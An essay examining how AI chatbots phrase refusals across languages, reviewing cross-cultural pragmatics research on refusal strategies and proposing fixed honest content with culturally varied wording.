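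The most important result for rubrics is that a reply can be polite and still fail to meet the expectations of taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, yet only 41.7% met Iranian expectations in the scenarios that called for taarof. In one scenario, a professor points a student to the best chair in the room, and the model, playing the student, says thank you and bows slightly. That is courteous by most standards, but the student should have insisted that the professor take the chair.

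Only part of this carries over to a chatbot that declines a request. TaarofBench has the model play a person in social offers and similar exchanges, and it doesn't test how a model should turn down a request for help. Many of the failures were also in what the model did, such as taking the chair, so better phrasing wouldn't have fixed them. A chatbot that won't write a false job reference can't switch to writing one because etiquette favours a yes. The warning about measurement does carry over, since a general politeness score can miss something that Iranian readers would notice at once. There is only a hint about refusals themselves. Testers in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models often gave the explanation first in Farsi, and suggested that Farsi speakers might find an outright refusal impolite.

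### What would be wrong with a single rubric

Even if the argument's premises are true, a critic who calls a single rubric incoherent could mean several things, and the argument doesn't support all of them.

The critic might mean that the criteria conflict, so that no reply can satisfy all of them. Criteria that only list forms rarely conflict. A Korean reply can contain a short apology, a statement of inability and no criticism of the user, just as an English one can. A conflict could arise if the rubric also required an effect, for example "state the refusal outright" together with "don't sound rude", and if speakers of some language found every outright refusal rude, however much the speaker softened it. The critic's argument doesn't establish this, and Takahashi and Beebe's data suggest that it isn't true of Japanese. Japanese speakers who imagined refusing an employee's request for a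 raise typically began with sympathy or a positive remark, gave a reason, and then said that they couldn't do it. An employer can be blunter than most people, but the example shows that a speaker can refuse outright and still be polite by Japanese standards.

The argument does support a different complaint, that equal scores can hide unequal effects. A rubric might give one point each for an apology, a statement of inability and the absence of judgement, so that an English refusal and its Korean translation both score three out of three. If English readers find theirs neutral and Korean readers find theirs cold, the developer still sees two perfect scores and has no reason to look further. Training on those scores then compounds the mistake. The nearest thing to a measured case is the gap between the politeness ratings and the taarof scores, though it involves a classifier that wasn't designed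 for Persian etiquette.

Finally, the critic might only mean that a single rubric works tolerably but separate rubrics would work better. This complaint needs the most evidence, though it sounds the mildest, because the critic has to compare two whole systems. Separate rubrics are harder to audit, and they can also be wrong. A Thai rubric that got Thai manners wrong could leave Thai users worse off than a translated English one would. The argument from form and effect doesn't make this comparison.

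Tenzer and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. They had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace e-mails from English into Japanese using three prompts. One just asked for a translation, another said that the recipient was a Japanese colleague, and the last explained the norms of Japanese business writing. Fifty native speakers rated the tone. The study found that prompts tailored to the culture could improve the fit, which suggests that local guidance can help. But the experiment supplied the reader's culture and the workplace setting, and a chatbot seldom has that much information about its user.

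### A language is not a culture

The main objection to following the norms of each language is that people who share a language don't always share manners. Persian is spoken in Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan, and in large communities in Los Angeles and Toronto. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and English in far more. Anyone who writes a rubric for refusals "in Persian" has to choose whose manners to follow, and would probably end up with those of Tehran. TaarofBench itself offers some evidence of this problem. When the scenario called for taarof, heritage speakers gave the expected response only 60% of the time, and even native speakers failed to give it in nearly one case in five.

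Bilingual users complicate this further. Someone who grew up in Toronto with Iranian parents may know taarof from family dinners but not want to use it with a chatbot. They might also find a curt North American refusal unpleasant and want a style that neither rubric describes.

Manners also vary with the occasion within one language. LSE's *The Intercultural Edge* (2025), a briefing from the London School of Economics, summarises a study by Wilson and Rose that compared refusal e-mails by ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini and human writers. The chatbots tended to refuse first and explain afterwards. The human writers tended to explain first, which the briefing calls the norm in business communication. The 36 teachers who rated the e-mails gave the human ones the highest marks, although Gemini's were not significantly worse. So reasons-first refusals are not peculiar to Farsi or Japanese, since instructors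 in business English like them too. (Most of these teachers worked in Asia, which may have influenced their taste.)

Researchers themselves readily treat differences between languages as differences between cultures. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when a user states something false. Four of the seven models contradicted the user outright less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. The researchers note that this fits the idea of "high-context" cultures, where people leave more unsaid than in the "low-context" cultures of English and German speakers. But millions of Yoruba speakers in Nigeria also speak English, and switching languages doesn't change their culture.

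The manners of the models that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested also seem to have depended on the language of the prompt and little on the country it named. Every model scored higher when the prompt was in Persian, while removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made hardly any difference to the larger models. An Iranian who wrote to such a model in English would probably get a reply with foreign manners, and an Afghan who wrote in Persian might get one with Iranian manners.

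Models can also mistake a stereotype for a norm. In one scenario, a woman in an Iranian company offers a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o, playing the co-worker, declined on the grounds that sharing food wasn't appropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders". Taarof does call for ritual refusals, but the norm in this scenario doesn't depend on gender. A grader who checked only whether the model had declined could have marked the answer correct.

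The objection weakens the proposed remedy, a separate rubric for each language, more than it weakens the argument. If manners vary among Persian speakers as well as between Persian and English, a single list of forms will have even less uniform effects than the argument assumed. But such rubrics would repeat the problem on a smaller scale, by treating one community's habits as those of everyone who shares its language. Keeping the English style everywhere is also a choice of whose manners to follow, and the explicit, barely softened refusals that Li and colleagues found will suit some readers better than others.

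Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend giving users transparent control over cultural adaptation, so that the system doesn't have to infer their background. A person could then ask for plain refusals in Persian or gentle ones in English. But many people will never change this setting, so the developer still has to decide how the model should refuse them.

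## The case for fixed content and varying wording

A developer could fix what every refusal has to tell the user and let the order, apologies, formality and perhaps directness follow local habit. The user with the medicine leaflet would always learn that the dose was missing, and the Korean reader wouldn't get a literal translation of an English refusal. Nobody seems to have argued for this full position on AI refusals, but several people have defended something close to it or put part of it into practice.

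### Partial versions of the view

Software companies already treat their messages this way. Microsoft publishes style guides for translating its products into dozens of languages, with separate guides for French in France and French in Canada. The conventions differ, but every version of an error message has to report the same error.

*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) comes closer to a rubric. Its dialogues, written by GPT-4.1, follow American, Chinese and Korean manners. When the model revised a Korean or Chinese scene to suit local norms, graders gave separate scores for how well it fitted the norm and for "semantic fidelity", or whether it kept the original intent. A refusal rubric could split its scores in the same way. However, the dataset's twelve kinds of social behaviour don't include refusing, and a scene between two friends rarely contains safety information that a revision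 could lose.

Language teachers offer a more principled defence. In *Criticality and Creativity in L2 Pragmatics*, Ishihara (2025) argues that native speakers may be the wrong model for learners' manners, and borrows a principle from pronunciation teaching, that being intelligible matters more than sounding native. Gomez-Laich (2016), in *Second language learners' divergence from target language pragmatic norms*, reviewed 11 studies of learners who know the local norm and choose not to follow it. In one study, Jordanian students refused in English differently from Americans, and some said they were more comfortable that way because speaking like Americans felt like imitation.

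The learners' right to their own style doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no identity to protect, but the standard of intelligibility does. When a chatbot refuses in Persian, it has to be clear to Persian speakers, though it doesn't have to sound like a native speaker.

Developers can also vary the wording of refusals in training while keeping the reason the same. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) paired 15 versions of a refusal statement, some formal, some terse and some sympathetic, with unchanged explanations. Models trained on this mixture answered more of the harmless questions that look harmful than models trained on a stock phrase did. So wording can affect which requests a model turns down, as well as how polite it sounds. A developer who trained a different style into each language would need to check that the model hadn't started refusing Korean speakers, for example, more often.

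### A content test and four refusals

The view needs a definite list of what to fix. A short test could ask three questions about any refusal:

1. Can the user tell what the chatbot will not do?
2. Is every reason it gives true?
3. Does the user know what help is still available?

OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for most of this in their honesty rules. A refusal that gives no reason can still pass the second question, and Anthropic also allows such refusals. A tester could check the first and third questions by showing the refusal to a native speaker and asking whether they will get what they wanted and what they could ask for next. The second is harder to check, because only someone who knows why the model refused can tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

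Suppose a user has spent three days at home with flu and hasn't seen a doctor. Their employer wants a medical certificate, and they ask a chatbot to make one up, with a doctor's name and signature. The four refusals below are invented examples.

| Pattern | Refusal, in English | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| American English | "I'd like to help you sort this out with work. I'm sorry, but I can't write the certificate, because no doctor has examined you. I can help you write to your manager." | Positive feeling, regret, refusal, reason, alternative |
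| Japanese | "It must be hard to worry about work when you are ill. I am very sorry, but a certificate has to come from a doctor who has examined the patient, so I am unable to write one. If it would be of any use, I could help with a message to your company." | Sympathy, apology, reason, refusal, tentative alternative; the Japanese would use honorific forms |
| Persian | "A certificate like this has to come from a doctor. Forgive me, I can't write it. I am at your service for a letter to your employer." | General reason, apology, refusal, alternative; "forgive me" is the literal sense of an everyday Persian "sorry" |
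| German | "I won't write this certificate. No doctor has examined you, so it would be a forgery. I can help you write to your employer." | Refusal, reason, alternative; the German would probably use the formal "you" |

The American version follows the order in CARLA's *American English Refusals*, with a positive remark, then regret, then the excuse. The Japanese version follows how Takahashi and Beebe's speakers turned down an employee's request for a raise, but adds an apology because a chatbot isn't the user's boss. Siebold and Busch's *(No) need for clarity* (2015) supports an outright no in the German version, because it found that German speakers preferred more direct and explicit refusals than Spanish speakers did. It doesn't settle where the no should go.

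The Persian version has the weakest basis. *A closer look at explanations in refusals* (Fang and Zhao, 2026) cites a study in which explanations usually made up more than 30% of Persian speakers' indirect strategies, and another in which Iranian learners of English gave less specific explanations than Americans. Neither finding shows where the explanation goes in a refusal. The Persian version puts it first only because testers noticed that AI models often do so in Farsi.

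All four versions pass the test, but each could easily fail it. A Japanese speaker might naturally stop at "so writing one would be a little…", which leaves the reader to infer the answer to the first question. The Persian version could end after its first sentence, and the user might take it as general information about certificates. The American version could cite the lack of the clinic's template, which isn't the real reason, and the user would probably reply by pasting one in. The German version could stop after "I won't write this certificate" and never mention the letter.

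A refusal can answer all three questions and still be a poor one. "I don't forge papers for shirkers, but I'll help you write to your boss" answers them all, but it insults the user. Someone who knows the language well still has to judge the tone.

### Excuses an honest chatbot can't make

The second question rules out many of the excuses people normally give. Fang and Zhao asked 100 Chinese university students to write refusals to eight requests, such as a boss wanting overtime or a stranger wanting to borrow a phone, and collected 777 explanations. About 64% cited something outside the speaker's control, such as a sick mother or a broken electric bike. Only 19% cited a choice, such as "I want to use it myself", and the rest were too vague to classify.

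The students' preference fits earlier research that Fang and Zhao draw on, which found that people get less angry at reasons the speaker couldn't control, such as "My car broke down", than at reasons like "I didn't want to go". But half of the 777 explanations concerned timetable clashes, prior commitments or family, and a chatbot has none of these.

People's excuses are also often untrue. CARLA teaches learners of Japanese that a white lie can save face, and that it is normally considered polite to give a reason beyond one's control rather than admit to not wanting to do something. A close friend may appreciate the truth more. Griswold (2018), in *Contrasting Pragmatic Elements of L2 Japanese and L2 English Learning*, suspects that being caught in a white lie has worse social consequences in Western countries. Stadler (2025), in *Conventionalization, expectation, politeness and pragmatic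 impact*, describes German speakers as valuing honesty above polite white lies.

These are broad descriptions of whole cultures, and plenty of Germans have surely made up an excuse. But if the descriptions are even roughly right, the honesty requirement isn't culturally neutral, because it barely changes the German refusal but removes a courtesy from the Japanese one that many people would consider kind.

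The requirement is still worth keeping for a practical reason. A white lie does little harm between acquaintances who both know the convention and don't intend to check, but a chatbot's user is more likely to act on what it tells them. If the chatbot claims that the system is too busy to produce documents, the user will ask again in an hour, when they could have been writing to their employer.

A chatbot can still often cite a rule or a risk honestly. Among the students' explanations, 25 appealed to a right to refuse, such as labour law on overtime, and 11 to a risk, such as a loss of privacy. Fang and Zhao classed every appeal to rights as outside the speaker's control and every mention of risk as the speaker's own choice. On their theory, "a certificate requires a doctor's examination" should therefore cause less offence than "I'm worried this could get you into trouble". However, they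 didn't ask anyone to rate the refusals, and a user might regard a company's rule as the company's choice. A rule is also an honest reason only if it is why the chatbot refused, so blaming the law when the model declined on its own judgement would be another white lie.

A reason can be vague and still be true. An AI that says "A certificate has to come from a doctor" avoids mentioning that this user never saw one, which spares them a small embarrassment. Among the 63 students who gave a reason in every situation, 79 of the 89 vague explanations went to a teacher or a boss, which suggests that vagueness can be a form of deference. Vague reasons won't suit everyone, though. According to CARLA's *British Refusals*, a refusal in British English tends to need a concrete and specific reason.

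A chatbot can use most of the other softeners in the 1990 classification as long as they are true. It can acknowledge that being ill and chased for paperwork is unpleasant. It can offer the letter, or state a real condition, such as "If a doctor did see you, I can help you ask for a copy." It can probably say "I'm sorry" too, since most readers presumably take the phrase as a courtesy, though whether a machine can regret anything is an open question. "I wish I could" is more doubtful, because it implies that the chatbot would forge the certificate if it were allowed to. The chatbot should not say "I'll think about it" or "next time, definitely", because it won't think about it and should refuse next time as well.

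Self-criticism, a common form of politeness in Japanese business letters, needs particular care. In the experiment by Tenzer and colleagues, one e-mail asked a supervisor for two more days because a dashboard was out of date. When the prompt explained Japanese etiquette, GPT-4.5's translation added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly", an admission that was not in the English e-mail. The fifty Japanese raters saw only the translations, so they could not tell that the model had changed the facts as well as the level of politeness. A developer who lets wording vary needs a separate check on content to catch such changes.

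### Whether directness is part of the content

The first question in the test is whether the user can tell what the chatbot won't do, and the answer depends on the user. CARLA's *Exercise 4* cites a study in which native speakers of Japanese left 24% of their refusal expressions unfinished, more than half of these when speaking to someone of higher status. A user who grew up with this habit will probably understand "writing one would be a little…" as a refusal, but someone who learned Japanese at university may miss the refusal and wait for the certificate.

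Learners can understand some indirect refusals. Griswold summarises studies in which American learners of Japanese found indirect refusals easier to understand than indirect opinions, perhaps because so many Japanese refusals use stock phrases. But indirect opinions are hard to understand, so people can still miss an indirect refusal. Griswold also mentions an American businessman who didn't realise that "we will consider it" meant no.

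People can adjust a refusal to the listener. Research that Griswold cites suggests that Japanese speakers soften theirs less when talking to foreigners. A chatbot seldom knows who is reading, so the fixed content has to include an outright statement that it won't write the certificate.

This brings the view much closer to a single style again. It also has a drawback in training, because the models in *Refuse without Refusal* that learned from explanations alone, with no refusal statement, were even better at answering harmless questions. A developer would have to find another way to prevent needless refusals, or accept a few more of them to keep refusals clear.

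The wording can still vary a lot, and Tenzer and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters to readers. They had GPT-4.5 translate five e-mails from an employee to a supervisor: a refusal to attend a work event outside office hours, a request, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you note. As the prompts gave more information about the Japanese reader, the translations used more formal names and stronger expressions of apology and thanks, while their directness hardly changed. Average ratings for appropriateness rose from 5.52 out of 7 for a plain translation to 5.72 when the prompt described the recipient, and to 5.83 when it also explained the etiquette. Readers can apparently prefer a softer message that is about as direct. The gain is small, though, and the averages combine all five e-mails, so they don't isolate the effect on the refusal. Writing to a supervisor also calls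 for more deference than a chatbot would normally owe its user.

Tenzer and colleagues also propose cultural profiles that users could select, such as "Japanese workplace" or "U.S. workplace". The profiles are meant for e-mails from one person to another, but they could also set how a chatbot refuses its user. Under the middle view, a profile could change the honorifics and move the reason to the front, but it couldn't remove the statement that the chatbot won't write the certificate.

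Some refusal styles don't meet that condition. Siebold and Busch found that Spanish speakers leaned towards indirect refusals and vague answers without a clear result. Leaving the result open may be considerate between friends, who can settle the matter later or let it drop. A chatbot that did the same with the medical certificate would fail the first question. A developer who adopts the test is therefore choosing to give Spanish speakers plainer refusals than many of them would give each other.

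## How much refusals differ between languages

A developer who lets the wording of refusals vary between languages needs to know how much people's wording varies. Fang and Zhao report that explanations are the most common way to soften a refusal in Chinese, Arabic, English and Persian. Speakers differ more in what they say around the explanation, how specific they make it, and whether they also say no.

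Most of the research compares another language with American English, so it shows more about how Koreans or Italians differ from Americans than about how they differ from each other.

### Japanese and American refusals

Many later studies copy the questionnaire that Takahashi and Beebe published in 1987. They counted how often 20 Japanese speakers and 20 Americans, each writing in their own language, used each formula. The table gives each group's average per person over all twelve situations.

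| Formula | Japanese speakers | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("no", "I can't") | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Excuse or reason | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Avoidance | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Attempt to dissuade | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Alternative | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Principle or philosophy | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Positive opinion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gratitude | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Empathy | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The Americans used about twice as many direct formulas as the Japanese speakers, but each American still used only four in twelve refusals, so most American refusals didn't include an outright no. Japanese speakers were much more likely to avoid the matter, for example by hedging or changing the subject.

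But directness didn't depend only on culture. The weaker Japanese learners living in the United States used six direct formulas each when they wrote in English, more than either group of native speakers. Takahashi and Beebe think these learners were falling back on simple expressions, and a direct refusal such as "I can't" is easy to produce.

Americans and Japanese speakers ordered the formulas differently when refusing a boss's party invitation, much as they did with a friend's dinner invitation. Americans typically praised the invitation, expressed regret and gave an excuse. Japanese speakers opened with praise or an apology, then gave an excuse, and sometimes finished with another apology or something evasive. When refusing a request for a raise, many Japanese speakers began with sympathy, but no Americans did.

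In one situation, a cleaning woman had broken a vase and offered to pay for it. Americans told her not to worry and briefly explained why. Japanese speakers told her not to worry, added a philosophical remark such as "Things with shapes eventually break", and then reassured her again. They also cited principles and regulations more often than Americans did, but averaged less than one such remark per person.

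These typical orders describe the groups only loosely. Takahashi and Beebe usually counted a formula as typical if at least 40% of a group used it, or eight people out of 20. A typical order is therefore partly a composite, and some members may have written nothing like it. The two languages also had much the same order in three of the twelve situations, including refusing a request from someone senior.

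Rank mattered more to the Japanese speakers than to the Americans. Takahashi and Beebe cite their earlier study with Robin Uliss-Weltz, in which Japanese speakers expressed regret more often than Americans to people above them and less often to people below them. Japanese excuses were also often much vaguer than American excuses.

In a Purdue University dissertation, Mariko Itoh Henstock found a similar pattern across seventeen situations. Japanese speakers were deferential towards superiors but blunt and friendly with equals and juniors, whereas Americans were deferential to everyone. Most of the Americans learning Japanese overgeneralised and gave polite, indirect refusals in every situation. A developer who trained a chatbot to "be indirect in Japanese" could easily make the same mistake.

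Role plays support some of these findings. Ebsworth and Kodama (2011), in *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, had eight pairs of Japanese women and eight pairs of American women act out one woman refusing the other's request. The Japanese speakers often implied the refusal or postponed the answer, which fits their high score for avoidance in the questionnaire. But the Americans frequently offered alternatives in the role plays, whereas in the questionnaire the Japanese speakers had offered more than twice as many. With groups this small, it is unclear which nationality offers alternatives more often.

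### Asian and Western languages

The Korean evidence seems at first to support the idea that a developer could write one refusal style for Asian languages and another for Western ones. *Pragmatic transfer and proficiency in refusals of Korean EFL learners*, a Boston University dissertation, gave 40 native speakers of Korean and 37 of English a questionnaire based on Takahashi and Beebe's. The Koreans' refusals had a tentative, figurative and philosophical tone, and advanced learners carried that tone over into English.

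Verzella and Tommaso (2020), in *The Pragmatics of Refusing a Request in Italian and American English*, summarise a 2004 study by Kwon with similar findings. Koreans paused, hesitated and apologised before refusing, while Americans preferred thanks and praise. Verzella and Tommaso also say that the Americans never gave explanations, which is hard to reconcile with Fang and Zhao's account of the same study. Fang and Zhao report that Americans refusing a superior often mentioned plans with partners and children, while Koreans mentioned plans with their parents or a parent's illness.

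Mandarin speakers refuse differently from Korean speakers. Both papers describe Liao and Bresnahan's 1996 comparison of Mandarin and American English. The Chinese participants used fewer formulas than the Americans, apparently to end the awkward moment quickly. They rarely said anything like "I'd like to", for fear that they would then have to comply. When refusing a superior, they often gave more specific reasons than Americans did, whereas Japanese speakers tend to give less specific ones. A single "East Asian" refusal style would therefore be wrong for at least one of these languages.

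Refusals also differ between Western languages. Verzella and Tommaso compared 50 students at North Dakota State University with 50 at the University of Molise in Italy. Student helpers chatted to each participant about international friends, then asked them to join a group that helped foreigners practise the local language. Members would have to meet for two hours three times a week, which gave busy students a good reason to refuse.

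| What the students did | Americans (of 50) | Italians (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused outright | 19 | 14 |
| Refused indirectly ("It's a great idea, but I'm busy") | 12 | 13 |
| Left the matter open ("I'll think about it") | 19 | 23 |
| Relied on praise to soften the reply | 30 | 13 |
| Relied on an explanation | 24 | 35 |
| Relied on an apology | 8 | 15 |

The last three rows overlap, because some students combined two softeners. With groups of 50, a difference of four or five people could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that Americans are more direct than Italians. The researchers also classified each reply by its main emphasis, so they may have undercounted outright refusals. They counted one Italian reply that included "so I can't" as an explanation with an apology.

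The difference in praise is too large to be due to chance. The Italians also revealed more about themselves. One told a stranger that she was about to graduate and didn't know what she would do next, whereas only two Americans elaborated on their reasons.

In this experiment, strangers of equal standing made a request, which is closer to a chatbot's situation than a dinner invitation is. An honest chatbot still couldn't copy the personal explanations that most distinguished the Italian refusals.

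Refusals also differ between European languages. Siebold and Busch found that German speakers were direct and Spanish speakers vague, and Verzella and Tommaso add some detail. The German speakers often expressed appreciation, much as Americans do, while the Spanish speakers relied on explanations, postponement and expressions of uncertainty. Spanish students said they found it hard to refuse openly because they wanted to make a good impression.

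Verzella and Tommaso also describe a 2003 role-play study by Félix-Brasdefer, in which Americans were more direct than Latin American speakers of Spanish, even with people of unequal status. The Americans also expressed more positive opinions, and learners kept this habit when they spoke Spanish.

Verzella and Tommaso suggest from results like these that speakers of Romance languages may explain and postpone more than speakers of Germanic languages when they refuse. But this hypothesis rests on a handful of studies that used different methods. The Italians' apologies and explanations also resemble the Korean refusals in Kwon's study at least as much as they resemble the American ones.

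### Egyptians and Americans

Researchers often describe Arabic speakers as indirect, and some studies support this. A 2007 study found that Yemeni men refused less directly than American men. In Egypt, however, the difference is smaller or absent.

*Socio-Pragmatic Variation in Everyday English and Cairene Arabic Refusal Conversations* (Yousseif, 2021) compared refusals by 30 Americans and 25 Egyptians. An interviewer read them twelve situations aloud, including three requests, and they answered in their own language. The table gives the share of formulas that were direct.

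| Who makes the request | Americans | Egyptians |
|---|---|---|
| A boss who wants an extra hour or two of work | About 11% | 11% |
| A classmate who often skips class and wants to borrow notes | 36% | 31% |
| An employee who wants the weekend off | 25% | 24% |

The share of people who used a direct formula differed by at most five percentage points between the nationalities, but by at least 20 points between the boss and the classmate in both countries. Nine of the 25 Egyptians used one with the boss, and 19 did with the classmate. One American told the classmate, "I'm tired of pulling you along."

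The two groups differed in other ways. Americans used an average of 5.4 formulas per refusal and Egyptians 3.2, though Arabic has a reputation for being wordier. When refusing the boss, over half the Americans began with something soothing, such as regret or a wish to help, while over half the Egyptians began with the reason. Yousseif also found that Egyptians were somewhat more direct than Americans with equals across all the situations combined, and that Americans expressed more gratitude.

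Yousseif's design closely resembles that of a 2002 Egyptian–American study by Nelson and colleagues, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. According to Fang and Zhao, Nelson and colleagues found that giving reasons was the main refusal strategy in both languages, and that Arabic speakers used it more often, particularly when refusing someone of lower status.

*Saying no*, a study at the University of Alabama, found no significant overall difference in how directly native Arabic speakers and native English speakers refused. The researcher had predicted that the Arabic speakers would be less direct.

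Accounts of Nader Morkus's research on Egyptian refusals show how easily differences between languages can be overstated. Verzella and Tommaso cite a 2014 role-play study in which Egyptians refused less directly than Americans and were especially reluctant to be direct when status was unequal. Yousseif reports that Morkus's 2009 study found no difference in indirectness. Both findings might be right, since results can vary with the participants and situations chosen, but neither is enough to describe refusals in Arabic generally.

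Darwish (2016) found in *Refusal Strategies in L1 and L2 among Undergraduate Egyptian Students* that 100 Egyptian students mostly used indirect refusals in both Arabic and English. Takahashi and Beebe's American participants did too. Without a comparison group, a finding that Egyptians refuse indirectly may only reflect how people refuse in general.

### Variation within one language

Two samples of Americans can differ as much as Americans and Japanese do. In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Refusal Speech Act by Persian L2 Learners*, Hashemian (2021) gave a twelve-situation questionnaire to 40 Americans and 40 Iranians. The Americans used 266 direct formulas, an average of 6.7 each. That is 2.6 more than the American average in Takahashi and Beebe's study, where Americans and Japanese speakers differed by only 2.0. The situations weren't identical, which may explain part of the difference, but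 the comparison shows that an "American level of directness" is unstable.

The Iranians used less than a third as many direct formulas as the Americans, whether their total was 61 or 76 (Hashemian's tables give both). The Americans were engineers at one company in Washington, D.C., and the Iranians were literature students. Engineers and students may refuse differently in any country, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with language.

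A study of 50 Persian and 50 English-language films, which Verzella and Tommaso summarise, also found that Persian speakers were less direct. It found more postponement in Persian, whereas Hashemian counted ten cases in each group. Persian speakers probably refuse less directly than Americans on average, but these studies can't show by how much.

How directly people refuse depends at least as much on the situation as on the sample. In Yousseif's study, 24 of 30 Americans used a direct formula to refuse the classmate who wanted notes. Only 19 of 50 North Dakota students refused the conversation group outright, though they were also speaking to an equal. The researchers coded the replies differently, which accounts for some of the gap. But a classmate who skips lectures also seems to deserve less tact than a stranger who is trying to help foreign students.

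Americans also order the parts of a refusal differently depending on the other person's status. According to CARLA, they usually open with something positive when refusing a request from a superior or a subordinate, but with an equal they go straight to regret and an excuse. A developer who wanted to copy "the American style" would first have to decide whether the chatbot and the user are equals.

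The effect of social distance is harder to predict. In Brown and Levinson's formula, a refusal is more serious when social distance is greater, so people should soften it most for strangers. Fang and Zhao cite research by Nessa Wolfson suggesting that people are instead most polite to those they know moderately well, and least polite to those they know very well or hardly at all. They also cite a study in which learners of Greek seemed to refuse unfamiliar neighbours more directly than friends. If this pattern extended to chatbots, the most elaborate refusals might not suit first-time users or people who talk to the chatbot all day.

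Refusals can differ by region even within one language. Verzella and Tommaso report that Félix-Brasdefer compared Spanish speakers in Mexico and the Dominican Republic and found that the Mexicans used a wider range of refusal strategies, while the Dominicans took fewer and shorter turns.

These national comparisons also draw on participants from particular regions. In Félix-Brasdefer's *Politeness in Mexico and the United States* (2008), the Mexicans came from Tlaxcala and the Americans from Minnesota. Verzella and Tommaso's participants grew up in Minnesota and North Dakota or in two regions of southern and central Italy, and may not refuse the way people in New York or Milan do.

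Individuals from the same country also differ. The 50 American students in that study faced the same request from people of the same status, but 19 refused outright, 12 refused indirectly and 19 left the question open. A guess about a student's approach based on nationality alone would have been wrong most of the time.

Institutional refusals deserve more study, because a chatbot that cites a company's rules has more in common with an official than with a friend. *The art of saying no to university students* examined how 60 teachers at a private Saudi university declined students' requests in role plays. The teachers clearly preferred indirect refusals, and neither gender nor teaching experience made much difference. Because the university teaches in English and the study had no comparison group from another country, it can't show whether this preference is specific to Saudi Arabia or common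 among teachers generally.

### Written answers and English categories

Most of these findings come from people imagining a refusal, and Verzella and Tommaso object that people taking a written test have no one to offend. Yousseif also cites an experiment in which people used about four times as many words when speaking as when filling in a questionnaire.

Chatbot users, though, often read composed replies, so a written questionnaire may be a better guide to a chatbot's wording than a telephone conversation. A bigger problem is that refusing on a questionnaire has no real consequences. A student who writes an excellent refusal to an imaginary boss might agree to work late when a real one asks. Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire also had no place for a yes, so it couldn't record how often people would have given in.

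Written answers are also a particular problem in Arabic, because people write in a formal variety that they don't use in everyday conversation, so Yousseif collected spoken answers. But a chatbot that refuses in Arabic has to choose between the formal and everyday varieties, and a study of Cairene speech can't show how a reply in formal written Arabic should sound.

Even a carefully translated situation may not mean the same thing in another country. Yousseif replaced the request for a raise with a request for the weekend off because employees in Egypt seldom ask for a raise. A researcher who kept the original might have mistaken Egyptian participants' reaction to an unusual request for an Egyptian way of refusing.

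The coding can introduce its own bias. Most researchers use the 1990 classification, which began with Japanese and American refusals. Hashemian had to add a category for forms of address, because Persian speakers used titles to soften their refusals and the Americans never did. Korean and Japanese speakers can also show respect through verb endings and by choosing or omitting pronouns. A scheme that counts apologies and excuses can miss this completely, so a courteous refusal may look curt in the data.

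Verzella and Tommaso used fewer, broader categories, partly to rely less on English ones. This approach loses detail because each refusal gets only one label. Some linguists go further and want to discard terms such as "face" and "indirectness", which they regard as English ideas that distort descriptions of other languages. Discarding them would in principle make comparisons of refusal styles fairer, but it would leave most existing figures without a clear meaning.

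Some of the samples are also small. Twenty people per language, or eight pairs, can reveal a large difference but can't reliably measure a small one. University students are overrepresented too. Among the native speakers described here, the Italians, the North Dakotans, Hashemian's Iranians and Fang and Zhao's 100 Chinese participants were all students. A 60-year-old shopkeeper in Naples may refuse differently from a 20-year-old student in Molise, though both may use the same chatbot.

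### High- and low-context cultures

Researchers often explain their results with the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context cultures, where people leave more unsaid, and low-context ones. Writers usually classify Japan and the Arab world as high-context, and the United States and Germany as low-context.

Some evidence fits the idea that people refuse less directly in high-context languages. Japanese speakers avoided giving an answer nearly three times as often as Americans in Takahashi and Beebe's study, and German speakers were more explicit than Spanish speakers in Siebold and Busch's. But Yousseif, who describes Arabic as high-context and English as low-context, found Egyptians and Americans almost equally direct when refusing requests. After its own prediction failed, *Saying no* warns against generalising about the communication style of a culture or language from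 such work.

The distinction between high-context and low-context cultures is too coarse for refusals. It assigns a whole culture to one side, but Henstock's Japanese speakers were deferential with a superior and blunt with a friend. It also groups Chinese and Japanese speakers together, although they seem to differ from Americans in opposite ways when they give reasons. And the explanation is circular if a researcher calls a culture high-context because its people refuse indirectly, then uses that label to explain why they do.

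Fang and Zhao make a related complaint about comparisons between languages in general. Researchers who sample two countries tend to attribute any difference they find to culture, without testing other explanations. The comparison of engineers with literature students has this problem. To separate culture from other influences, a researcher would need to match the two groups by age and occupation and measure how much people vary within each group.

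None of this rules out real cultural differences. Verzella and Tommaso agree with the linguist Geoffrey Leech, who rejected an absolute divide between East and West and thought that people in different cultures share enough habits of politeness to make comparison worthwhile. The practical question is which differences persist when the method and the sample change.

### Which differences hold up

The most consistent finding is that Americans tend to soften refusals with praise or enthusiasm more than speakers of Italian, Korean, Mandarin and Latin American Spanish do, in speech as well as in writing. The difference from Japanese is smaller. German speakers do something similar to Americans, and Hashemian counted almost as many positive remarks in Persian as in American English. But a chatbot that begins every refusal in every language with "I'd love to help" would be following a habit that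 many of its users don't share.

There is also fairly good evidence that Japanese speakers use avoidance more, which appeared in both a questionnaire and live role plays, and that they are sensitive to rank, which two separate research projects found. The contrast between German and Spanish is plausible, and the one between Persian and American English probably is too, but measuring its size would require better-matched groups. Several studies found differences in how specific people's excuses are, though some of them examined learners writing in English rather than refusals in the learners' own languages.

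Claims about a language's overall directness have much weaker support. The results for Egyptian Arabic conflict, the Italian difference could be chance, and American directness varies greatly between studies. Every group used some outright refusals. Even the Japanese speakers, who used the second-fewest direct formulas after Hashemian's Iranians, used about two each, so these studies don't support a rule that a chatbot must never say "I can't" in Japanese.

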